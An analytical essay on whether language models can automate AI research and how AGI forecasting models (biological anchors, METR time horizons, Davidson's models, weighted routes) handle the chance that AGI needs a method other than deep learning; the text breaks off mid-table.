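Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that language models could do AI research. In 2022 the best models could do tasks that take a person about 30 seconds, and by 2026 they could do tasks that take about 12 hours. He thinks much of what AI researchers do breaks down into tasks of a few hours. That may be true, but the hard part of research is knowing which task to do next.

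### A discovery 20 years away

Suppose human researchers would need 20 years to discover the method. LLMs make 80% of the work ten times faster, and the other 20% goes on at human pace. The discovery then takes

$$20 \times \left(0.2 + \frac{0.8}{10}\right) = 5.6\ \text{years}.$$

More generally, if a share u of the work stays at human pace and the rest becomes s times faster, the time in years is

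$$T = 20\left(u + \frac{1-u}{s}\right).$$

| Share at human pace | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 years | 1.2 years | 1 year |
| 10% | 3.8 years | 2.2 years | 2 years |
| 20% | 5.6 years | 4.2 years | 4 years |
| 50% | 11 years | 10.1 years | 10 years |
| 80% | 16.4 years | 16 years | 16 years |

The share of the work that the models don't speed up limits how much time they can save. If that share is 20%, making the models ten times faster again saves 1.4 years, while cutting the share to 10% instead saves 1.8 years. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has run into it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Once its model Claude was writing most of the company's code, human review of that code became the constraint.

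The example treats a discovery as a fixed amount of work. If discovery depends on luck instead, the same arithmetic applies to the odds, and a 5% chance of success each year becomes about 18%. The bigger problem is that nobody can know what share of the work stays unchanged for a discovery that hasn't been made yet. That share includes the years spent waiting for someone to have the right idea, unless the models can produce the idea too.

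### What OpenAI measured

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI made all the measurements itself and calls them preliminary.

Some of its figures are weak evidence of research progress because they measure only how much its staff use the agents. By mid-August, its research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and the median researcher used over $600 worth of model output a day at the prices customers pay.

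OpenAI used a model to check whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, excluding cases the model couldn't classify. From January to July, the agents' success rates generally rose at several levels of difficulty. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a researcher had to step in at least once.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, from deciding what to study to communicating the findings. Every category grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the total. This measure somewhat understates the importance of planning, because a decision that redirects a whole project may fit into one sentence. But OpenAI adds that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and this kind of work would keep the unchanged share high.

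### Anthropic's experiments and its index

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. Models now far outperform people on this task, which has a fixed goal and a measured running time.

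Anthropic tested models' research judgement by collecting 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared the model's suggestion with what the researcher did. The best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and the best model in April 2026 won 64%. Anthropic chose moments when its researchers had made a poor choice, so the 64% doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than they do. The rise over five months is better evidence of progress, though a Claude model was judging other Claude models.

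In the most ambitious experiment, agents worked on an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

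Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, of the research organisation METR, analysed what the figure might imply for research. If engineers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and every project still needed code and other work in the same proportions, even instant coding could only double their output of both code and finished projects. An eightfold rise therefore means that the proportions have changed, and engineers now write code for ideas that wouldn't have been worth the trouble before. Some of those ideas will be good, but the number of good ideas will rise less than eightfold. These conclusions are Kwa's own, and some of his colleagues disagree.

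In September, Anthropic introduced an R&D Automation Index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic examined internal records such as Slack messages and had its own models rate the work. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* None of the work reached AL5.

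The index measures who does the work, and a company could hand over a quarter of its work to AI without going any faster. Even if the 26% had once taken 26% of everyone's time and now took none, the overall speed-up would be only about 1.35 times. Any larger speed-up has to come partly from work that people and Claude do together.

### An outside estimate of the acceleration

METR published the first independent measurement in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From mid-August to late October 2026, it had access to Anthropic's data on training, compute and unreleased models, and it interviewed staff. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*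 Overall, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

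Anthropic's own assessments had found no sustained doubling. Its document on Haiku 5.5 put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and METR got a higher figure because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and thought it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). A doubling also surprised people outside Anthropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

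The doubling is still uncertain. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, who defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, although AI companies give it access to their models.

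The estimate is still far better evidence than employees' reports of their own productivity. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said they were up to 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, and METR gave those answers very little weight. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with few respondents and coarse questions. METR had reason to be wary, because in an experiment it ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people probably haven't got much better at estimating their own speed.

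If the doubling applied fully to the discovery that is 20 years away, the wait would fall to 10 years. Across METR's range, it would be about 7 to 15 years.

### Whether the speed-up carries over

Language models' ability to improve existing methods may not fully carry over to finding new ones. A researcher who changes the way a company trains its LLMs can usually see within hours or days whether a score went up, and an agent can repeat this all night. But a new method often starts out worse than the mature one it will replace. Neural networks lost to other techniques on many tasks in the 1990s and 2000s, and an agent told to raise the score would have abandoned them, as most people did.

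Little of the work that OpenAI and Anthropic measured was the conceptual work that a new paradigm needs. The agents in the supervision experiment came closest because they proposed their own hypotheses, but they had a clear metric to improve. According to McCandlish's summary, METR's view is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested open-ended research more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents couldn't recall the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the people who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome. Two cases aren't many, and researchers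 may judge a machine's work harshly when it answers their own question differently. But this is what one would expect if models had become good at carrying out research before they became good at deciding what is worth finding out.

Anthropic admits that it is unclear whether today's training methods and architectures can produce that kind of judgement, but argues that the field rarely depends on it, because ideas like the transformer come years apart, and in between researchers make something larger, see what breaks and fix it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe past progress similarly in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). They note that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen roughly threefold each year, mostly through many small improvements.

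This is a good argument that automated research will speed up the direct route. It gives much less support to someone who thinks LLMs will never become AGI but hopes they will find what replaces them, because that would take one of the rare ideas. The rare ideas may also have mattered more than one would expect from their number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains it could explain between 2012 and 2023 to one change, the switch from recurrent networks to the transformer.

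Anthropic describes a future in which progress stalls because more compute and data can't produce good research judgement. Getting past the stall would then take a new idea, such as an architecture to replace the transformer. But recognising such an idea takes the same judgement. If today's models lack it, people will have to find the idea, which is the step this argument expects automated research to take.

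### Algorithms and proofs found by machines

Doubters often put the point more strongly and say that LLMs can only refine ideas that people have already had. The best reply is a list of things that people had not had. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, which works in a loop:

1. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores any version of it.
2. An LLM reads some of the best versions so far and proposes changes.
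3. The scoring program runs the new versions and records how well they do.
4. The system keeps the promising ones and starts again.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous general method, from 1969, needed 49. AlphaEvolve also made one component of the software that trains Google's Gemini models 23% faster. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, because the component took up only about a twentieth of that time, another example of Amdahl's law.

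Mathematics has moved faster still. Genewein and colleagues list an OpenAI proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. They also mention a proposed proof, written so that software can check it, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. Two companies' models have produced candidate refutations of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely held belief about how long some logic puzzles must take to solve. These refutations may be wrong, but if even one is right, it would be odd to call it a refinement of what people already knew.

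People had posed all of these problems, however, and any answer to them is either right or wrong. Nobody can write a scoring program for "find the idea that leads to AGI", but a program could probably score more parts of the search than the doubters assume. For example, agents could try many learning rules on a small version of Dohare, Sutton and colleagues' test of continual learning, and a rule that passed might be an important part of a new method, even if no agent could explain why it worked.

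There is a small precedent for a program using one method to find another. In 2020, Esteban Real and colleagues at Google published AutoML-Zero, a search that started with empty programs, changed them at random using basic mathematical operations, and kept those that learned best to tell small images apart. It found a two-layer neural network trained by backpropagation, a method that had taken people decades to develop. But the researchers had chosen the operations and the tests, and they already knew that such a network could be found. An LLM can make much better guesses than random changes, but its guesses come from the existing literature, which might steer it away from a method very different from deep learning.

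### Experiments and computers

A language model doing research would still have to wait for its experiments to run. OpenAI says compute limits progress and may become a more important limit as others disappear, and its figures from August show high demand for it. That month, OpenAI tightened security on work with Astra after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the next week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers switched chips to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. They evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting. If that is normal, an agent that produces ten times as many ideas will mostly add to the experiments waiting for compute.

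Better ideas can reduce the number of experiments needed, because an agent can skip those it predicts will fail. Testing a new paradigm can also take little compute. AlexNet was trained on only two graphics cards, and the best translation model in the original transformer paper took three and a half days on eight. At that scale, a large AI company could test thousands of unusual methods a year.

But a small-scale test may miss a method's strengths. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over recurrent networks grows with scale, so an agent that compared the two only at a small size would have underrated the transformer. GPT-3's ability to learn tasks from its prompt would have been even easier to miss. Compute therefore limits the search less if the new method's advantages appear at small scale. Byrnes should be optimistic about this, since he thinks his algorithm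 needs little compute, but someone who expects those advantages to appear only at enormous scale has to compete with LLM developers for the largest computers.

METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in compute, data or algorithms that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. It doesn't have much confidence in this, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

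### When better models speed up the next improvement

Companies are using the models to build their successors, so the models will change during the search, which the example has so far ignored. A better successor may reduce the share of the work that still goes at human pace. If that share stays at half, the discovery takes 11 years, but if it falls to 20% along the way, the discovery will come sooner.

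Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors built simple models of this feedback in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Two of them summarise it in a METR note (2026), where they write that the most uncertain quantity is how much an increase in an AI model's abilities speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. They give several reasons an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data and compute, slow experiments and the possibility that models become good at AI research without becoming better at much else. They don't think the evidence for any of these is overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reach a compatible result in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), where growth becomes explosive if the feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to new ideas.

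Neither result shows what the accelerated research would find. All of it could go into better LLMs, which would be rational for a company as long as LLMs keep improving. Genewein and colleagues treat a change of paradigm and recursive improvement as separate pathways beyond AGI, which may run in parallel. The same separation makes sense before AGI, because feedback speeds up the search, but a person or model still has to decide to look beyond LLMs.

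### Why this route is hard to classify

An anonymous LessWrong post from early 2023, *For the Record*, predicted that the first superintelligence, a system far beyond any person, would contain no deep learning at all. Under the post's terms, a superintelligence with even a few network layers for processing images would prove the prediction wrong, but one running on hardware that deep learning had helped design would not. By the same reasoning, the prediction would be correct even if an LLM had discovered the superintelligence's algorithm from start to finish, provided the algorithm itself used no deep learning. One commenter thought the more important question was whether an AI built with machine learning could build its superintelligent successor.

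This contribution is incidental under the composition test, as the author says. But "incidental" is a strange word if the LLM did all the work, and an LLM that could do all the work might already be an AGI. A system that chooses its own research problems, invents a new theory of learning and carries out the experiments can do one of the hardest cognitive jobs there is. If it could do most other jobs too, AGI would have arrived by the direct route before the new method existed. For an LLM to do all the work and still be only an indirect help, it would have to be brilliant at AI research but well below people at much other work. That is possible, since research on algorithms gives quick feedback, unlike running a school, but the range of abilities that fits this description may be narrow. The range is wider if the model does most of the work and people supply the key idea.

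Agents could also move beyond deep learning without anyone noticing or deciding to. Suppose they make ten thousand small changes to a transformer, each of which improves a score. The final version may have no layers and no single measure of error, and it would then count as a different method under the rules proposed earlier for defining deep learning.

Whether deep learning counts as a direct route or an indirect help matters less to a forecaster on this route than on the others. Someone who is certain that AGI needs another method can normally ignore most progress in LLMs, but not if LLMs are searching for that method. For that person, exam scores matter less than how often researchers have to step in, who chose the problem, and whether the experts who asked a question accept the agents' answer. These facts help indicate what share of the research LLMs don't speed up. If the rest goes ten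 times faster, cutting that share from half to a fifth shortens the wait by more than five years, even if no LLM ever becomes an AGI.

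## How forecasting models build in an answer

Anyone who builds a model to predict the date of AGI has to decide how to treat the chance that AGI needs a method other than deep learning. Some forecasters gave that chance a weight, some left it out, and one ignored methods altogether. This decision can change the predicted date by decades, but people who quote the dates rarely mention it.

### Biological anchors

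The best-known model of the early 2020s came from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) tried to predict when there would be transformative AI (TAI), which means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She asked when a developer could afford to train it as one enormous model. She estimated how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods, then how quickly better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets would bring that amount within reach.

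Nobody had trained such a model, so she took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and looked for ways, called anchors, to estimate the computation behind it.

| Anchor | What it measures | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain computes from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks that last seconds or minutes | 10³² | 20% |
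| Genome | Training a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks that last hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks that last months or years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | What all animal brains have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Training would take more than any anchor suggests | – | 10% |

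The weights are Cotra's own. The medians come from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a 2022 summary that swaps the weights for the short and long horizons.

The lifetime and evolution anchors are simple multiplications. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds performs a total of 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this total about a thousandfold because networks need far more practice than children do. For evolution, she assumed that the average ancestor was about as clever as a nematode, a tiny worm. If 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time, each performing 10⁴ FLOP per second, they performed 10⁴¹ FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution.

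The other four anchors use the formula

$$\text{training compute} = F \times H \times D,$$

where F is the compute the model uses per second of experience, H is the horizon in seconds, and D is the number of training examples, which Cotra estimated from scaling laws. The horizon is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network has made it better or worse. For writing grammatical sentences it may be a single word, but for running a company it may be years. With F at 10¹⁶ and D at roughly 10¹³, a horizon of one second gives 10²⁹ FLOP, one day gives about 10³⁴ and one year about 3 × 10³⁶. Cotra called this her biggest source of uncertainty.

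Her medians are higher than this sum suggests, partly because she removed amounts of compute that companies could already afford. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft, used about 10²³ FLOP in 2019. She argued that if that were enough for TAI, some company would have built it. She made a similar argument against the genome anchor. If it were right, about $2 million would have paid for a mouse-sized network that learns new video games as quickly as people do, and nobody had built one.

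The model gave TAI an 8% chance before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

### The last 10%

The model accounts for the direct route in the row labelled "none of these". Cotra gave this row only 10% because the evolution anchor allows for almost twenty orders of magnitude more compute than anyone could afford. She doubted that experts who were pessimistic about machine learning had ever considered a training run of that size. She thought 25% was also defensible, but couldn't see how anyone would defend 50% or more.

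When she calculated dates, she assumed that in this 10% of cases, where none of the anchors is enough, TAI would not arrive this century. That assumption leaves no chance of an incidental contribution before 2100.

One can vary this assumption by giving another method a 5% chance of appearing in each year from 2020 and keeping the rest of the model the same.

| Weight on "none of these" | TAI by 2050, with no other method before 2100 | TAI by 2050, with a 5% chance a year of another method |
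|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 55% |
| 25% | 39% | 59% |
| 50% | 26% | 65% |

More doubt about deep learning makes TAI by 2050 less likely in the middle column but more likely in the last column. The probability rises in the last column because a 5% yearly chance adds up to 79% over thirty years, while the anchors give only 52% when one of them is right. The 5% is invented, but the example shows that a sceptic about deep learning doesn't have to expect AGI later. Cotra knew about the omission. According to Epoch AI, she thought her model gave too low a probability for distant dates, since the field would probably have found other paths by then.

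One commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that released the model, compared it to a climate model and thought everyone should derive their forecast from some version of it. Someone who thinks data is the bottleneck, for example, can enter a higher compute requirement. That works for obstacles that money and computers can overcome, but the need for an idea nobody has had can't be expressed as a number of FLOP.

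### Why the date now looks too late

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Scott Alexander thinks that most of the forecast's assumptions have held up but that one number made its result wrong. Cotra had expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch's data from 2020 to 2025 put the annual gain at 200%. Over ten years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by about 14 and the second by about 59,000.

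Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She assumed a longer halving time of two or three years because she expected a transformative task to be harder to improve on than a fixed test. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Researchers later found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where more easy gains remain, than on old ones such as AlexNet's image classification.

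Cotra had expected effective compute, which counts both hardware and algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, eleven orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon anchor. Closing that gap would take 20 years at the rate she expected, but less than 11 at the measured rate, reaching the anchor in 2031.

These figures can also be used to check the anchors. Six years of 10.7-fold annual growth bring the largest training runs to the equivalent of about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is more than the median for the lifetime anchor, and AGI has not arrived. Suppose training runs pass the medium-horizon anchor in 2031 and there is still no AGI. If each anchor is treated as a single threshold, this rules out the four that require the least compute, which hold 65% of the weight. "None of these" holds 10 of the remaining 35 points, so its probability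 rises from 10% to 29%. The model can therefore count against the direct route, but only after many years.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI, thinks we can learn almost nothing about AGI from this kind of arithmetic. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, he rejected Cotra's method in a long essay but expected AI earlier than she did.

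Yudkowsky explained part of his reasoning in a 2021 conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. People know in detail how brains and computers use energy, and they can see that the energy use of one doesn't predict that of the other. Nobody could have worked out the power consumption of a data centre from the 20 watts a brain uses. Yudkowsky argued that the same must be true of computation, and that it seems otherwise only because nobody knows how AGI will work. In his view, anyone who learned how the first AGI uses its compute would stop thinking of the brain as a guide.

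A change of paradigm makes this worse for the forecaster, because the compute an AGI needs depends on its algorithm. An estimate for a huge transformer is irrelevant if the first AGI isn't a transformer. He accepted that GPT-3 gave some support to people who believed in scaling, but it didn't convince him that a much larger GPT would match a person.

Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, agreed that Cotra's method had most of the specific weaknesses people had pointed out. But in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended it as a way to estimate a bound on how late TAI is likely to arrive. He also thought Yudkowsky was attacking assumptions Cotra hadn't made about how developers would build TAI. Cotra estimated when one very expensive method would become affordable, and anyone who finds a cheaper method before then will build TAI sooner.

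The reply can be written as a formula. If brute-force training would produce AGI at time B and some other method at time M, AGI arrives at the earlier of the two, so

$$P(\text{AGI by } t) \geq P(B \leq t).$$

A new paradigm can only bring the date forward. This is a good reply to Yudkowsky, who also expected AGI sooner, but not to someone who thinks that training a network will never produce AGI, whatever its size. For that person B never comes, so the inequality gives a lower bound of zero on the probability. The firmness of the bound depends on the 10% assigned to "none of these", or on whatever larger share a sceptic would assign. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Karnofsky's summary of the method on Cold Takes, bases the case for the bound on the expectation that developers will reach some of the more extreme amounts of compute this century. That case depends less on the exact weights,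 but it still requires brute force to work at those amounts.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives each side some credit. No new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky had in mind has appeared, and the reasoning models of 2024 were too small a change to count. But Yudkowsky had also argued that if deep learning needed until the 2050s, someone would find another way before then. So AGI should come earlier than Cotra's date, either because deep learning gets there quickly or because another method replaces it. Alexander thinks deep learning is getting there quickly. He may well be right, but AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody can yet tell whether the anchors were right.

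### Epoch's Direct Approach

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed a way to estimate the compute needed for AGI without using the human brain as a reference. They called it the Direct Approach because the estimate comes directly from scaling laws. They imagined a judge who has to decide whether a person or a model wrote a text. The longer the text a model can write before the judge notices, the longer the tasks it should be able to take over from people.

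For a perfect judge, each token shifts the odds by an amount that depends on how far the model's loss L is above the floor E. To reach odds of 100 to 1, the judge needs on average about

$$k = \frac{\ln 100}{L - E}$$

tokens. Chinchilla's loss is about 0.25 above the floor on the constants that its developers published, so the judge would need only 19 tokens. Multiplying the network and its data by ten raises this to 37.

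If an AI has to produce 5,000 tokens, about the length of a short scientific paper, before a perfect judge is sure, training it would take about 3 × 10³⁹ FLOP with the same constants. Human judges are much worse, and if a person needs 50 times as much text as a perfect judge, the requirement falls to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. One guess about human judges therefore changes the estimate by a factor of a hundred billion.

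Barnett and Besiroglu regard the result as an upper bound, since a model could become useful at a job long before its writing is indistinguishable from a person's. But their method assumes the direct route and doesn't allow for its failure. It assumes that a loss that keeps approaching the floor eventually gives a machine that can do anything people do in writing. It therefore offers no estimate to someone who thinks that text prediction will stall, or that the formula will break down before then.

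### Davidson's two models

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, went to the other extreme in 2021 with a report on semi-informative priors. He asked what someone should expect who knew only how long people had been trying to build AGI and roughly how often projects of that ambition succeed. If p is the chance of success in the first year and n years have passed without success, the chance of success within the next m years is

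$$P = \frac{m}{1/p + n + m - 1}.$$

Davidson started the count in 1956, when AI became a field of research, and used 1 in 300 as his central value for p. In 2020, after 64 years without AGI, the formula gave a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. He also ran versions that counted growth in researchers and compute instead of years, and his central estimate across all the versions was 8%.

These calculations treat deep learning and hand-written rules alike. In the yearly version, the year GPT-3 came out counted only as another year without AGI, so it slightly lowered the estimated chance for the next year. The result therefore can't help anyone choose between the routes, but it gives a starting point to someone who distrusts every argument about them. That person would then need strong evidence that LLMs are close to AGI to raise their forecast from a few per cent.

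Davidson's 2023 takeoff model extended Cotra's framework to include AI that helps with AI research. His best guess was that a model able to do all cognitive work would need about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 methods, and one able to do a fifth of it about ten thousand times less. At 3.6-fold growth a year, going from a fifth to all would take around seven years. In his model, rising investment and the AI's own contribution to research shortened this to about three years.

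According to Astral Codex Ten, this feedback moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043, and when John Crox put Epoch's newer figures into the model in 2025, it gave 2030. The measured speed-up at Anthropic suggests the feedback is real, though the company got that speed-up by improving LLMs.

Davidson's model includes automated research, but it represents every discovery as a reduction in the compute needed to train the same kind of system. This works for many improvements, including big ones such as the transformer. It works badly for a skill that the old method can't learn with any amount of compute, because there is no compute requirement to reduce. The model therefore describes LLMs finding better ways to train LLMs, and is of little use for predicting whether they would find a replacement for LLMs.

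### METR's time horizon

Many recent forecasters start from what AI agents can do rather than the compute used to train them. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has agents attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve that relates an agent's success rate to the time people took. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, however quickly the agent works.

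In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes, GPT-5 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 320 minutes. In March it corrected its method, which lowered the recent values by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours, the last value that METR's tasks can measure with any confidence. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only "at least 16 hours" and warned that it has too few long tasks to measure reliably above that length.

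The doubling time is also uncertain. METR's January table gives 89 days since 2024 and about seven months since 2019, while later estimates by other groups are around four months. The following dates start from 16 hours in March 2026.

| Doubling time | Horizon of one working month (167 hours) | Horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | early 2027 | late 2027 |
| 4 months | spring 2027 | summer 2028 |
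| 7 months | early 2028 | spring 2030 |

These dates can be dates for AGI only if the trend continues, which requires developers to keep finding improvements as good as the reasoning training of 2024. Extrapolating the horizon therefore assumes that whatever LLM developers do next will work as well as what they did before, but not that scale alone is enough.

For such a forecast to hold, the tasks also have to represent other work. METR's tasks have clear goals and mostly automatic scoring, which suits the way companies train reasoning models. In 2025 METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 more realistic software tasks, and the model's code passed the tests in 38% of attempts. None of the code METR inspected was good enough to use without changes. Newer models are much better, but code that passes a test can still need more work.

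The forecast date also depends on the success rate required. An employer would rarely accept a worker who fails half the time, and time horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. When METR first evaluated GPT-5, the model's horizon was over two hours at 50% but about 25 minutes at 80%. Requiring 80% adds a few doublings, which delays the date by a year or so if the trend holds.

The most serious doubt is whether models can do long jobs, because released models don't keep learning as a person would. Astral Codex Ten argues that AGI probably doesn't need to handle tasks that take years, since people can divide most projects into shorter tasks and many employees of AI companies have worked there for less than a year. The point about projects is fair, but a new employee may bring a decade of experience from earlier jobs.

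### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, used METR's trend in its April 2025 scenario *AI 2027* and has since revised its models. The forecasters extrapolate the horizon until agents can do the coding in AI research. They then estimate how much this speeds up research and how long it then takes to reach systems that surpass people at everything. Astral Codex Ten reports their guess that serious self-improvement starts at a horizon of a few weeks to a few months, although the figure on METR's scale might be quite different.

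Some versions of the model assume that each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, all the later ones together take 36 more, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The argument for an infinite horizon is that an AGI could do anything a person can, however long the person would take, so its horizon would have no upper limit. A steady exponential trend never reaches infinity. But the date when the horizon becomes infinite follows from the assumed 10%, and a few years of noisy data can't distinguish such a curve from a steady exponential. The blogger titotal made this criticism at length in 2025.

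The group assumes that deep learning leads directly to automated coding. After that, its scenario also allows for an indirect route, since the agents in *AI 2027* discover new forms of memory and training. A forecaster who expects LLMs to find the next method could therefore use the model with few changes. Someone who thinks agents will become excellent programmers but lack the judgement to find a new paradigm should accept the forecast up to automated coding and reject the rest.

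Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to test influential models of this sort as rigorously as climate models are tested. A good test would be to change the assumption about the method and publish how much the forecast date moves.

### A weighted sum over the routes

Forecasters can also state that assumption openly. They give each route a weight, which is the probability that the first AGI will come that way, and estimate the chance of AGI by a certain year on each. The overall probability is

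$$P(\text{AGI by 2035}) = \sum_r w_r \, P(\text{AGI by 2035} \mid r).$$

The numbers in the following table are illustrative. "Unrelated" means that deep learning did not help produce the first AGI, which includes the case where deep learning delayed it.

| Route | Weight | Chance by 2035 on this route | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.42 |
| Incidental | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.105 |
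| Unrelated | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.53 |

The weights should reflect that the routes compete. If a new method could overtake LLMs in 2033, the direct route gets less weight even if LLMs would have reached AGI in 2036. When AI has to meet several requirements, the latest of their dates is the one that counts, as a commenter on *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* noted about Cotra's model. A forecaster who thinks AGI needs both more compute and a way to retain what it learns should therefore use the later date within a route, and average only over mutually exclusive alternatives.

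Now suppose a result comes in that was twice as likely if the direct route is right as if either of the others is. By Bayes' rule the weight of the direct route becomes

$$\frac{0.6 \times 2}{0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 1} = 0.75.$$

The other weights fall to about 0.19 and 0.06, and the total rises from 0.53 to 0.59. The change is modest for a fairly informative result because the incidental route already had a decent chance by 2035. The same result may also show that LLMs are closer to AGI than the forecaster had thought. If that raises the chance on the direct route from 0.7 to 0.8, the total reaches 0.67.

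### Which results separate the routes

A result changes the weights only if it is more likely under one view than another. The likelihoods below are again invented, and each row starts from a weight of 0.6 for the direct route.

| Result | Chance if direct | Chance if not | New weight of direct route |
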